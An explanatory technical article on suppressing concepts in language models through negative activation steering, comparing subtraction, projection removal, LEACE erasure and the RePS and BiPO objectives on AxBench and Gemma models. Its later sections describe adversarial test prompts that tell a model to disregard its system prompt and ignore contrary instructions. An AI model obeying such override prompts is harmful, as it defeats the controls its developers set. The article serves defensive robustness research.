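# Steering language models away from a concept, and how far the suppression generalises

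## What it means to steer a model away from a concept

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the user's prompt or the model's trained weights. Most research on the technique pushes a model towards something, such as a cheerful tone or constant mention of a particular bridge. Negative steering makes the model express a topic, tone or trait less than it otherwise would. Researchers build such an edit from a limited set of example texts, so it matters a good deal how far the effect generalises beyond them.

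A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for a token at a given layer is that token's activation. After the last layer, the model compares the activation with every entry in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, a score for that entry as the next token, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

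Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If that holds, moving an activation along the direction should make the concept more prominent in the output, and moving it backwards should make it less so. The usual way to find a direction is to collect texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, average the activations of each group, and take the difference:

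v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

The result, v, is a steering vector. The method is older than large language models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2016 work that used it to control the visual attributes of generated images.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used a typical version of this method. They instructed a model to write text that showed a trait such as joy or evil, sampled 500 responses, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each one. For comparison, they used either 500 texts with the opposite trait or 500 texts that the model generated from an empty prompt. This choice affects suppression because a joy vector built against gloomy texts points from gloom to joy, so subtracting it should push the model into gloom. Subtracting a vector built against the empty-prompt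 texts should mostly just remove the joy.

### Subtracting the vector and removing the projection

To steer, a program replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv. The number α is the steering factor: its sign sets the direction and its size sets the strength. The simplest negative steering is the same operation with a minus sign. Two alternatives look first at what the activation already contains. Let w be the steering vector scaled to length 1. The projection h·w then measures how far h extends along the concept's direction, and the three operations are:

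- Subtraction: h − kw, with the same positive number k for every token.
- Projection removal: h − (h·w)w, which deletes the part of h that lies along w and nothing else.
- One-sided removal: h − max(0, h·w)w, which deletes that part only where the projection is positive. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use this form in training and credit the idea to a 2003 paper by Widdows.

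An example with two numbers per activation shows how the two methods differ. Let w = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a token in a passage about the concept has the activation (2, 1). Its projection onto w is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Projection removal subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6), leaving (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Subtracting 5w = (3, 4) instead gives (−1, −3), whose projection is −3.

A token unrelated to the concept might have the activation (−1, 0) and the projection −0.6. One-sided removal doesn't change this activation, but subtracting 5w lowers its projection to −5.6.

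| Activation | Projection at the start | After subtracting 5w | After projection removal | After one-sided removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, −3), projection −3 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 | (−4, −4), projection −5.6 | (−0.64, 0.48), projection 0 | (−1, 0), projection −0.6 |

Removal can only take out the part of h that lies along w, so it stops at zero. Its counterpart in positive steering scales that part up and has a similar limit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that it can amplify a feature but cannot induce one that was not already present. The limit matters less for suppression, although a later layer may write the concept back after the edit. Because removal is linear, developers can guard against this by building it into the weights, so that the matrices that write to the residual stream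 cannot add anything along w. Subtraction has some safety margin without this change, because it pushes the activation well past zero.

A steering vector can be trained with one suppression operation and used with another. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained their vectors on preference pairs, using one-sided removal to suppress the concept, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that the finished method suppresses it by simply adding the vector multiplied by a negative factor.

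### How overshoot reaches unrelated text

Subtraction moves the activation at every token by the same amount, so a factor large enough to suppress the concept where it is strong will be too large where it is weak or absent. The concept is absent from most text. The unrelated activation above ended more than nine times as far from zero as it began. Later layers were trained on activations in the ordinary range and may handle such a value badly. Subtraction also makes the model more likely to write words that happen to point in the opposite direction from the concept.

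*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows how suppressing a concept can promote unrelated words. The paper introduces Steerling-8B, a model that learns a separate vector for each of its labelled concepts during training. Every vocabulary entry has a positive or negative alignment with each concept. Plain suppression subtracts a multiple of that alignment from the entry's logit, which raises the logit when the alignment is negative. For a concept that covered academic and commercial publishing, this promoted "problem" and "breakpoints", which have no evident link to publishing. This single example does not show how common the problem is. The paper's remedy was to subtract only where the alignment is positive. This is the same gate as in one-sided removal, but it acts on logits at the end of the model instead of activations midway.

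To assess how steering affects general performance, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy, roughly the model's average surprise at the true next token, on a million tokens of ordinary web text. In all the models they tested, cross-entropy was lowest near a steering factor of zero and rose on both sides. Their theory explains this shape using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For a small steering factor α, the increase is approximately cα², where c comes from a variance and so cannot be negative. There is no linear term because training has already minimised the loss, so a small step in either direction raises it. Doubling a small factor therefore roughly quadruples the increase, and a negative factor has about the same effect on cross-entropy as a positive one of the same size.

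At very large factors the curve flattens out because the model normalises its activations before it computes the logits, and a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else in them. The prediction then no longer depends on the prompt. These results concern adding and subtracting difference-of-means vectors, and they do not carry over directly to projection removal. In the example, one-sided removal leaves the token's activation unchanged because its projection is negative. It still alters unrelated tokens with a positive projection, but only by the amount of that projection.

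### AxBench and its standard score

Comparing methods requires many concepts and a common way of scoring, and AxBench, a benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues, provides both. Its concepts come from a public catalogue of features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found in Google's Gemma-2 models. An SAE is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features. A language model then gives each feature a readable label, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The benchmark samples 500 concepts for each of four model layers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards particular tokens and often miss higher-level abstractions, so a good AxBench score is mostly evidence that a method works on narrow topics, not on broad character traits.

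Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of them positive. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer, even where it fitted poorly. The negative examples are answers that the model under study gave to other instructions, with no mention of the concept. Because different models wrote the two groups, a difference of means will pick up differences between the writers as well as differences in content.

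For the steering test, the model answers ten instructions from AlpacaEval, an existing collection of user requests, at each of 14 steering factors. An LLM judge, which is a language model that scores output against written criteria, then gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2:

- the concept score, for how well the answer incorporates the concept;
- the instruct score, for how closely the answer relates to the instruction;
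- the fluency score, for how natural the writing is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), and it is zero if any mark is zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Marks of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where an ordinary average would give 1.33. Gibberish therefore scores zero, however strongly it expresses the concept. Five of the ten instructions are used to choose the best factor for each concept, and the other five are used to calculate the reported score.

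For the instruct score, the judge is told to consider only whether the answer relates to the topic of the request, regardless of coherence or informativeness. An on-topic answer can therefore get a 2 even if it tells the reader nothing useful. This matters for suppression because being vague is one easy way to avoid a subject.

On this test the difference-of-means vector averaged only 0.239, against 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept. Yet the same vector was among the best at detecting concepts in text, with an AUROC of 0.942. (AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it, and guessing gives 0.5.) A linear probe, which is a classifier trained directly on activations, scored 0.940 in detection but only 0.098 in steering. So a direction can detect a concept very reliably and still be poor at changing what the model writes.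 Larger factors had a drawback for every method, since the instruct score fell steadily as the factor rose.

All these figures describe positive steering. To score suppression, the later paper by Wu and colleagues replaces the concept score with 2 minus the concept score, so that an answer free of the concept earns full marks. Few everyday requests call for a discussion of, say, file-system errors, so a model with no steering would usually pass. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the instructions to draw the concept out. Gibberish also lacks the concept, so the instruct and fluency scores are needed to detect a model that the steering has broken. Suppression and steering scores share a scale, but the two tasks are not equally difficult, so a higher suppression score does not show that suppression is easier.

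### Linear concept erasure makes a different promise

An older line of research removes concepts from activations with a mathematical guarantee. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) aim to defeat linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation to decide whether a concept is present. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on that class's mean, and by Jensen's inequality its expected loss cannot be lower than the loss at those average outputs. If the means are equal, the average outputs are too, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

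In steering terms, the condition is that the difference-of-means vector must be zero. Removing the activations' full projection onto that vector meets this condition at the edited layer. LEACE meets it with the smallest possible average change to the activations, by first rescaling them so that their variance is equal in all directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes at most one direction in those rescaled coordinates.

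Subtraction instead shifts both means by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change. In the worked example, the two projections were 2 and −0.6 before subtraction and −3 and −5.6 after it, a gap of 2.6 in both cases. A linear classifier with an adjusted threshold would detect the concept as easily as before, even if the model had stopped writing about it.

The reverse can happen too. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the activations that BERT, an older language model, produced when reading short biographies. Linear classifiers could then recover gender no better than by chance. Before the erasure, a separate classifier that predicted each person's profession was more accurate for one gender than the other, with a gap of 0.198 in true positive rate. Erasure cut the gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased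 activations, even though gender was still not linearly recoverable from them.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) does not treat low linear leakage as a guarantee of "complete concept removal", because a later model may infer the concept indirectly from other information that the erasure preserved. It therefore adds non-linear classifiers to its checks. The same concern applies to language models, whose layers are non-linear. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how well the models could still predict text. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, which shows how heavily the model relies on grammatical categories. They left for future work whether erasing a narrow topic changes behaviour in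 the expected way.

### Four tests of generalisation

In the weakest sense, suppression generalises if it works on held-out prompts, which concern the trained concept but were not used to build or tune the intervention. An intervention that fails on them has learned little beyond its examples. It is easy to tune on these prompts by accident, because choosing the steering factor is a form of tuning. AxBench splits its ten instructions in half for this reason.

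Adversarial prompts are designed to make the model express the suppressed concept despite the intervention, for instance by ordering it to disregard its restrictions or by including many examples of the unwanted behaviour. Good results on ordinary held-out prompts are weak evidence that the suppression will withstand adversarial ones, because ordinary prompts are not designed to overcome it.

Whether steering should also suppress related concepts depends on what the developer wants. Someone who suppresses talk of cats probably wants to suppress talk of kittens too, but not of dogs. A test has to state in advance which related concepts should be suppressed and which should remain, or any result can pass for success. Side effects are likely where concepts share directions, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues warn that steering can also alter concepts entangled with the target. AxBench checks for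 confusion between related concepts only in its detection task, which includes texts that use a related word in an unrelated sense, such as a text about a bank that holds money when the concept is rivers. Its steering score includes no such check, so a vector that suppressed half a subject area along with its target could still score well.

A concept is unseen if the builders used no training examples of it. Each concept needs its own steering vector, so testing on unseen concepts requires a system that can produce an intervention from a description. Wu, Arora and colleagues tried one in an appendix to AxBench. They fine-tuned a model to turn a concept's label into a steering vector, using a catalogue of about 16,000 concepts with the 500 test concepts held out. The generated vectors detected the new concepts almost as well as vectors trained on examples, with an AUROC of 0.945 against 0.965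 on the smaller Gemma model. The gap was larger in positive steering, where they scored 0.415 against 0.509 on that model and 0.466 against 0.630 on the larger one.

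## Training one vector to add and to remove a concept

AxBench's difference-of-means vector detected concepts well but steered poorly. Wu and colleagues instead choose the vector by its effect on what the model writes, using a training objective called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). The objective scores a candidate vector on example texts, and an optimiser uses the score to improve the vector in small steps while the model's weights stay fixed. RePS trains a single vector so that adding it to the activations should bring a concept into the output, and deleting the activations' projection onto it should keep the concept out.

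### The preference pairs

RePS needs pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. In AxBench's 144 examples per concept, the answers with the concept and the answers without it respond to different instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore generated an ordinary answer to each of the 72 instructions whose answers contained the concept, which gave them 72 pairs per concept.

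In one pair, the instruction is to name some minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling and casinos. The answer with the concept compares House Tyrell to chips on a roulette table and House Martell to a slot machine. The ordinary answer is a plain list of houses.

Because the two answers share an instruction, the subject of the question can't account for the difference between them. But they can still differ in other ways. In this pair, the gambling answer is a paragraph that names four houses, while the ordinary one is a list of ten. If that pattern is common, a vector trained on such pairs will carry some information about format and helpfulness as well as gambling. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of steering methods, still trains on pairs with shared instructions, also using 72 per concept.

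The instructions in the training pairs are unrelated to the concept, which appears only in the answers. So no pair shows a model avoiding the concept when a request invites it, which is the case that matters most to a developer who wants to suppress gambling talk.

### Language modelling and BiPO

Wu and colleagues compare RePS with two older objectives. In the formulas below, y is the ordinary answer and c is the answer with the concept. Given the instruction, the unedited model gives y the log-probability log p(y), the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean a more likely answer. p₊ is the probability under the same model with the steering vector added.

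Suppose both answers are 100 tokens long, and the unedited model assigns an average log-probability per token of −0.5 to the ordinary answer and −2.5 to the concept answer. Then log p(y) = −50 and log p(c) = −250. These numbers are invented, but the large gap is typical, because a model rarely mentions casinos in an answer about noble houses.

The language-modelling objective is the one most language models are trained with, applied here to the vector alone:

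loss = −log p₊(c)

Training adjusts the vector to maximise the probability that the steered model gives the concept answer. In the example, the loss starts at about 250. Training doesn't use the ordinary answers, and it only ever adds the vector, so anyone who negates the vector to suppress the concept is extrapolating.

Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) uses both answers and both directions. Cao and colleagues introduced it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), adapting a standard method for training models on human preferences. At each step, training draws a sign d, either +1 or −1, and adds d times the vector to the activations. Writing p_d for the resulting model, the objective is:

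D = [log p_d(c) − log p(c)] − [log p_d(y) − log p(y)]

loss = −log σ(dβD)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is near zero when dβD is large and positive, and grows roughly linearly when dβD is large and negative. D measures how far the edit has moved the model towards the concept answer and away from the ordinary one, compared with the unedited reference model. Training pushes D up when d is +1 and down when d is −1, because in the second case the program subtracts the vector and swaps the two answers. Both directions use the same vector, the same kind of edit and the same formula.

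The constant β, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model may drift from the reference. At the start of training, D is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises log p_d(c) from −250 to −200 and leaves the log-probability of the ordinary answer at −50. D is now 50, βD is 5 and the loss is 0.007. The gradient of the loss with respect to D has fallen to about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, but the steered model still gives the ordinary answer e¹⁵⁰ times the probability of the concept answer. BiPO's loss measures improvement over the reference, so it can be close to zero while the concept answer remains very unlikely.

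### How RePS treats the two directions

RePS removes the comparison with a reference model from the score and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. Both ideas come from SimPO, another method for training on preferences. Without the division, a long answer would look less likely than a short one simply because it has more tokens.

For the positive direction, with |c| and |y| as the lengths in tokens, the objective is:

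D₊ = (b₊/|c|) log p₊(c) − (1/|y|) log p₊(y)

b₊ = max(log p(y) − log p(c), 1)

The weight b₊ is large when the unedited model assigns the concept answer a much lower probability than the ordinary one. It multiplies only the concept answer's term, so training pushes hardest on the concept answers the unedited model is least likely to give relative to the ordinary ones. The name "reference-free" is slightly inaccurate, because the weight still depends on the unedited model. In the example, b₊ is 200 and D₊ starts at 2 × (−250) + 0.5 = −499.5. The improvement that nearly satisfied BiPO's objective raises D₊ only to −399.5, and the loss still pushes it up as strongly as before.

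For the negative direction, RePS changes the edit as well as the order of the answers. Instead of adding the vector, the program applies the one-sided removal described earlier. With p₋ for the model under that edit:

D₋ = (b₋/|y|) log p₋(y) − (1/|c|) log p₋(c)

b₋ = max(log p(c) − log p(y), 1)

loss = −log σ(D₊) − log σ(D₋)

D₋ rises as removal makes the ordinary answer more likely relative to the concept answer. Training therefore favours a direction whose removal makes the concept answer less likely without changing the likelihood of the ordinary one. The vector's length doesn't affect D₋, because removal depends only on direction.

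Removal has something to work on even though the instructions never mention the concept, because the program computes log p₋(c) by feeding the model the actual words of the concept answer and computing the probability of each next word. Before the model reaches the roulette table, the text already contains a deck of cards and a slot machine, and the activations should reflect that. Deleting the gambling direction at those tokens should make the next gambling word less likely. The negative half trains the vector to interrupt a topic that is already present in the text, which is close to what suppression requires.

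The signal is weak, however, because the unedited model already favours the ordinary answer on a neutral instruction. In the example, b₋ is 1 and D₋ starts at −0.5 + 2.5 = 2, which gives a loss of 0.13 before any training, compared with about 500 for the positive half. If removal lowered log p₋(c) from −250 to −350, D₋ would rise to 3 and the loss would fall only to 0.05. Wu and colleagues also note that the concept answer is usually so unlikely that b₋ stays at its floor of 1, so the weighting acts almost entirely in the positive direction.

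Wu and colleagues tried adding pairs that combined a request for the concept with an ordinary answer, which would make the negative half harder to satisfy. They also tried training without the negative half. They rejected both after comparing performance on a development set of three concepts. Since they tuned on that set by steering score, which rewards including the concept, the comparison is weak evidence of which version would have suppressed concepts best.

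The projection edit applies only to steering vectors. Wu and colleagues also trained LoRA, which makes small low-rank changes to a model's weights, and LoReFT, which edits activations with a low-rank transformation that depends on their current values. Neither method has a single direction to delete, so both use negative steering factors for the negative half instead.

### Sampling the steering factor during training

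Earlier methods usually trained a vector at a fixed factor of 1 and looked for a better factor afterwards. Wu and colleagues instead draw a random factor for each training step in the positive direction. The possible factors are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 for the Gemma-2 models, and ten times as large for the larger Gemma-3 models. At test time the search also covers higher factors, up to 50 for Gemma-2 and 400 for Gemma-3.

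This is because activations in these models are long vectors, and adding a short steering vector to one barely changes its direction. At a factor of 1, the optimiser has to lengthen the steering vector until it makes a difference. With larger factors, a moderate length is enough. The trained vectors had lengths of roughly 20 to 30, so factors from 2 to 20 produce edits between about 40 and 600 long. Wu and colleagues chose this range to match typical activations.

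Sampling also made training more reliable, with scores varying much less across the tuning runs. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compares results for the language-modelling objective with and without sampling. Vectors trained at a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.072 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and 0.024 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while vectors trained with sampled factors scored 0.663 and 0.788. The two sets of results come from different papers with different tuning, so sampling may not account for the whole difference.

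The best factor still varies between vectors, and finding it requires generating and scoring answers at 14 settings for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* avoids this by training the factor together with the vector. The paper estimates that this method needs up to 768 extra tuning runs at the start but uses less compute overall after about 55 vectors.

### Positive-steering scores from 2B to 27B

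Wu and colleagues tested the vectors on four Gemma models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The table gives their AxBench scores for positive steering. The prompting baseline is an instruction to include the concept, placed before the user's request.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
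| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | not tested | not tested |
| Language-modelling vector | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

RePS scored higher than language modelling in every column, but it beat prompting in only one, on the smallest model at layer 10. RePS scored 0.892 on the 9B model at layer 20, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 1.269 on the 27B model, compared with 1.547. In both cases, RePS achieved a little over four fifths of the prompting score.

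The advantage over language modelling is about 0.1 at layer 10 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, and between 0.01 and 0.04 elsewhere. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, and when they repeated two configurations with three seeds each, the top score varied by up to 0.05. An average over hundreds of concepts should vary less, but the lead of 0.011 on the 12B model is still only weak evidence of an advantage.

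The jump between the 9B and 12B columns may reflect more than model size, because the Gemma-3 tests covered 100 concepts instead of 500, allowed answers of 768 tokens instead of 128, and used better training data. AxBench divides its concepts into text, code and mathematics. It had drawn each group's training instructions from matching sources, but all the test instructions were general requests. For Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues drew all the training instructions from the general pool.

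These results test generalisation to held-out prompts, which is not guaranteed with only 72 training examples. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that even the smallest version of LoReFT could overfit on the 2B model, where it steered successfully on the training instructions but failed on new ones. A vector that makes the same change to every activation has less capacity to memorise its training examples. This may partly explain why the RePS vector beat the RePS-trained LoRA on the larger models, by 0.892 to 0.631 at layer 20 of the 9B model and by 1.269 to 0.982 on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues note, however, that a wider search over training settings might have helped LoRA.

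It is still unclear why RePS beats language modelling, and Wu and colleagues leave the question for future work. For the same concept, the two objectives produce vectors that point in similar directions and promote similar words. The vectors differ more when they are applied too strongly. In an answer about drying herbs, with a vector for positive sentiment at a factor of 40, the RePS vector produced garbled but recognisable phrases, while the language-modelling vector produced mostly stray words and commas. The LLM judge's fluency scores nevertheless followed similar trends for both. Because language modelling produced a similar direction without training for removal, much of a vector's ability to suppress a concept may come from locating the concept well, with the negative half of RePS adding comparatively little.

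### Why BiPO scored so low

BiPO's scores of about 0.2 are below even the 0.239 average of the untrained difference-of-means vector. Wu and colleagues "hypothesize" that this is because BiPO's formula scores the edited model relative to the reference model, which discourages large departures from it. AxBench requires large departures, because its concepts have no natural place in the answers. The worked example above shows how this could lower the scores, but no experiment in the paper isolates the reference model as the cause. Wu and colleagues also cite work on Google's Gemini in which BiPO was less effective on production-sized models.

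The training factor is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO only at a factor of 1, and describe its factors as a specialised set meant to optimise its performance. But language modelling at a fixed factor of 1 scored even lower than BiPO (0.072 and 0.024, as mentioned above), although it has no reference model to constrain it. Language modelling scored much higher in the later experiments with sampled factors. Without BiPO results under the same sampling, we cannot tell from the table how much of BiPO's deficit comes from its objective.

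The test may also suit BiPO badly, because BiPO was designed for pairs in which one answer shows a behaviour, the other shows its opposite, and a model might plausibly write either. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses it this way, training 32 vectors on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding answers for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Those vectors are trained so that subtracting them makes the model avoid a relationship with the user. In the AxBench pairs, the second answer is an ordinary one rather than an opposite. The low scores are therefore evidence about how well BiPO inserts improbable topics, not about how well it works on traits.

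### Later methods and the negative half

Several methods from 2026 score higher than RePS at adding concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* applies its vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, not to the generated text. When trained on preference pairs, the vector scored 0.803 on the 2B model at layer 10, compared with 0.756 for RePS, and 0.905 on the 9B model at layer 20, compared with 0.892 for RePS. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 1.102, compared with 0.947 for RePS and 1.060 for prompting.

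Restricting the edit to the prompt also reduced the damage to other abilities. On a short test of arithmetic word problems, the unsteered 9B model answered 93.0 per cent correctly. Adding a preference-trained vector at every token to insert an unrelated concept lowered accuracy to 4.2 per cent, while the four-token version lowered it to 66.8 per cent. AxBench's own score does not measure this loss of accuracy from positive steering at full strength.

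The gain came without any training in suppression. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* keeps only the positive half of the RePS objective, because it studies adding concepts. According to the paper, the method could cover both directions but would then need one trained factor for adding the concept and another for suppressing it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering changes a model's refusals, also uses the one-directional form of RePS.

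Two other methods change more than the training formula. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt. Its single-layer versions scored 0.903 and 0.900 on the 9B model at layer 20, barely above RePS, while a version that edits several layers scored 1.120, higher than prompting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a learned transformation of the activations that also works for unseen concepts. On those concepts it scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. RePS cannot be tested on unseen concepts because it needs 72 pairs for every concept. Both papers measure these gains in positive steering, so the results are not evidence that either method is better than RePS at suppressing a concept.

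## Testing the negated vector on new and adversarial prompts

Wu and colleagues train RePS vectors with projection removal but suppress concepts by subtracting the vectors. They test the vectors trained with language modelling in the same way. The 14 candidate factors are those from the positive-steering test with their signs reversed.

Neither objective subtracts a vector during training, so the test measures how well a trained direction works with an edit it was not trained on. Wu and colleagues report no suppression scores for removal, so it is unclear whether switching to subtraction helped or hurt.

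*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions that correctly detect a concept (texts with the concept score higher along them) but suppress it when added. Subtracting such a direction could well promote the concept. Vectors trained with RePS or language modelling are less prone to this problem because training selects them for their effect when added. But a vector that reliably adds a concept might still not remove it when subtracted, so subtraction needs a separate test.

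### Prompts that ask for the concept

The test uses the AlpacaEval instructions that Wu and colleagues rewrote to draw out each concept. In their template's example, the user wants emojis in an answer about the capital of the moon. These prompts differ more from the training data than ordinary held-out prompts would, because the user wants what the vector is meant to block.

The prompting baseline is a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. GPT-4o mini writes one for each concept. Each prompt tells the model to avoid the concept, even if its answer then doesn't directly address the question.

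The scoring follows AxBench, except that a concept score of c becomes 2 − c. Suppose an answer gets 0.5 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency. Its negated concept score is 1.5, and the overall score is:

3 / (1/1.5 + 1/2 + 1/1) ≈ 1.38

The LLM judge gives only whole marks, but Wu and colleagues also check formatting rules with simple programs, one of which gives 0.5 to an answer with a single exclamation mark.

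The harmonic mean penalises partial suppression only lightly. An answer with a concept mark of 1 and full marks for the rest scores 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, which is higher than any average in the results below. The concept mark brings the score down to zero only when the answer expresses the concept fully. An average of 1.2 could come from either of two vectors, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer. One works perfectly on 60 per cent of prompts and fails completely on the others. The other always keeps the concept out, but its answers get just 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency.

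Wu and colleagues do not state whether the judge is given the original instruction or the rewritten one. If it is given the rewritten one, an answer that leaves out casinos, as the developer wanted, may lose a point on the instruct score for omitting part of the request. That drop from 2 to 1 would lower the overall score of an otherwise perfect answer from 2 to 1.5. The effect may be small in practice, since the rubric covers only whether the answer relates to the topic of the request.

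The factor is selected on only five prompts and scored on another five, so the score depends on how the prompts are split. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tried ten random splits for RePS in positive steering, at layer 20 of the 9B model, and got scores from 0.831 to 0.906, with an average of 0.877. When it selected the factor on all ten prompts and scored the same ten, the score rose to 1.022, so tuning on the test prompts would have inflated the result by about a sixth.

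The suppression results don't include a baseline with no steering and no system prompt. Some rewritten prompts probably fail to elicit the concept, so the model would pass them without any intervention. Since all the methods face the same prompts, the scores can be used to rank them, but not to measure how much of a score is due to the intervention.

### Suppression scores on AxBench topics

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
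|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Language-modelling vector | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS vector | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting scores highest in every column, beating the better of the two vectors by 0.19 to 0.57, although it is weak at removing toxicity, which the next section covers. Its scores are somewhat lower on the Gemma-3 models. Those models could write longer answers, in which the concept has more chances to appear, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that larger models are worse at avoiding a topic.

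On the Gemma-2 models, RePS scores lower than language modelling in all four columns, by 0.006 to 0.054. These gaps are too small to show that RePS is worse, but training with projection removal brought no visible benefit on these models, even though that half of the objective was meant for suppression.

The layer made a bigger difference than the objective. Both vectors scored 0.27 to 0.29 lower at the later layer than at the earlier one on both Gemma-2 models. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but the drop is more likely due to the layer itself than to a harder list, because prompting scored almost the same on both lists (1.397 and 1.396 on the 2B model).

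On Gemma-3, RePS leads by 0.123 at 12B and 0.091 at 27B, but each average covers only 100 concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* replicated RePS's positive-steering result and found a standard deviation of 0.357 across concepts. If suppression scores vary as much, the standard error is about 0.036 for an average over 100 concepts and about 0.05 for the difference between two independent averages. Both vectors were tested on the same concepts, which should make the actual error smaller. The lead is probably real at 12B and a little less certain at 27B.

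The negative half of RePS may not explain this lead, because RePS also differs from language modelling in its positive half, and Wu and colleagues report no suppression scores for a version without the negative half. RePS was only slightly ahead in positive steering on the same two models, but that doesn't settle the question, because positive steering scores are a poor guide to suppression. At layer 20 of the 9B model, for example, RePS was 0.104 ahead of language modelling when adding concepts and 0.054 behind when suppressing them.

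### Twenty formatting rules under direct attack

A user can try to defeat a system prompt by telling the model to disregard it. To test this attack, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 rules that a program can check, such as answering only in Spanish, writing everything in capitals or including at least four hashtags. They trained vectors to make the model follow each rule, then negated the vectors to stop it from doing so. The LLM judge still scored relevance and fluency.

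They first tested the rules the same way as the AxBench topics, with rewritten requests that ask for the formatting, and chose the steering factors from the results. They then kept those factors for the attack prompts, so this tests transfer to adversarial prompts that were not used to choose the factors. One attack prompt asks when certain Broadway actors began their careers, tells the model that it is unsafe and that its task is to use a particular date format, and orders it to ignore any later instructions to the contrary.

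The table gives each method's score on the ordinary requests, followed by its score under attack. A system prompt doesn't depend on the layer, so its scores are the same in both columns for each Gemma-2 model.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the request | 0.843 → 0.774 | 0.843 → 0.774 | 0.924 → 0.561 | 0.924 → 0.561 | 0.769 → 0.427 | 0.774 → 0.275 |
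| Language-modelling vector | 1.083 → 0.750 | 1.005 → 0.428 | 1.198 → 0.873 | 1.030 → 0.542 | 1.041 → 0.728 | 0.969 → 0.700 |
| RePS vector | 1.039 → 0.808 | 0.983 → 0.557 | 1.124 → 0.952 | 0.960 → 0.518 | 1.104 → 0.870 | 0.960 → 0.734 |

Wu and colleagues present RePS as resilient to jailbreaks that defeat prompting, and claim that steering was more robust on all the models. This is true of each model at the better layer for RePS, but not at every layer. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the system prompt scored 0.774 under attack, well above both vectors, and at layer 31 of the 9B model it scored slightly higher than both. At layer 10 of the 2B model, RePS beat the system prompt by only 0.034, a small margin for a test with 20 rules, and the language-modelling vector scored below the prompt. The evidence for steering is much stronger at layer 20 of the 9B model and on the two Gemma-3 models.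 On the 27B model, RePS scored 0.734 and the system prompt 0.275.

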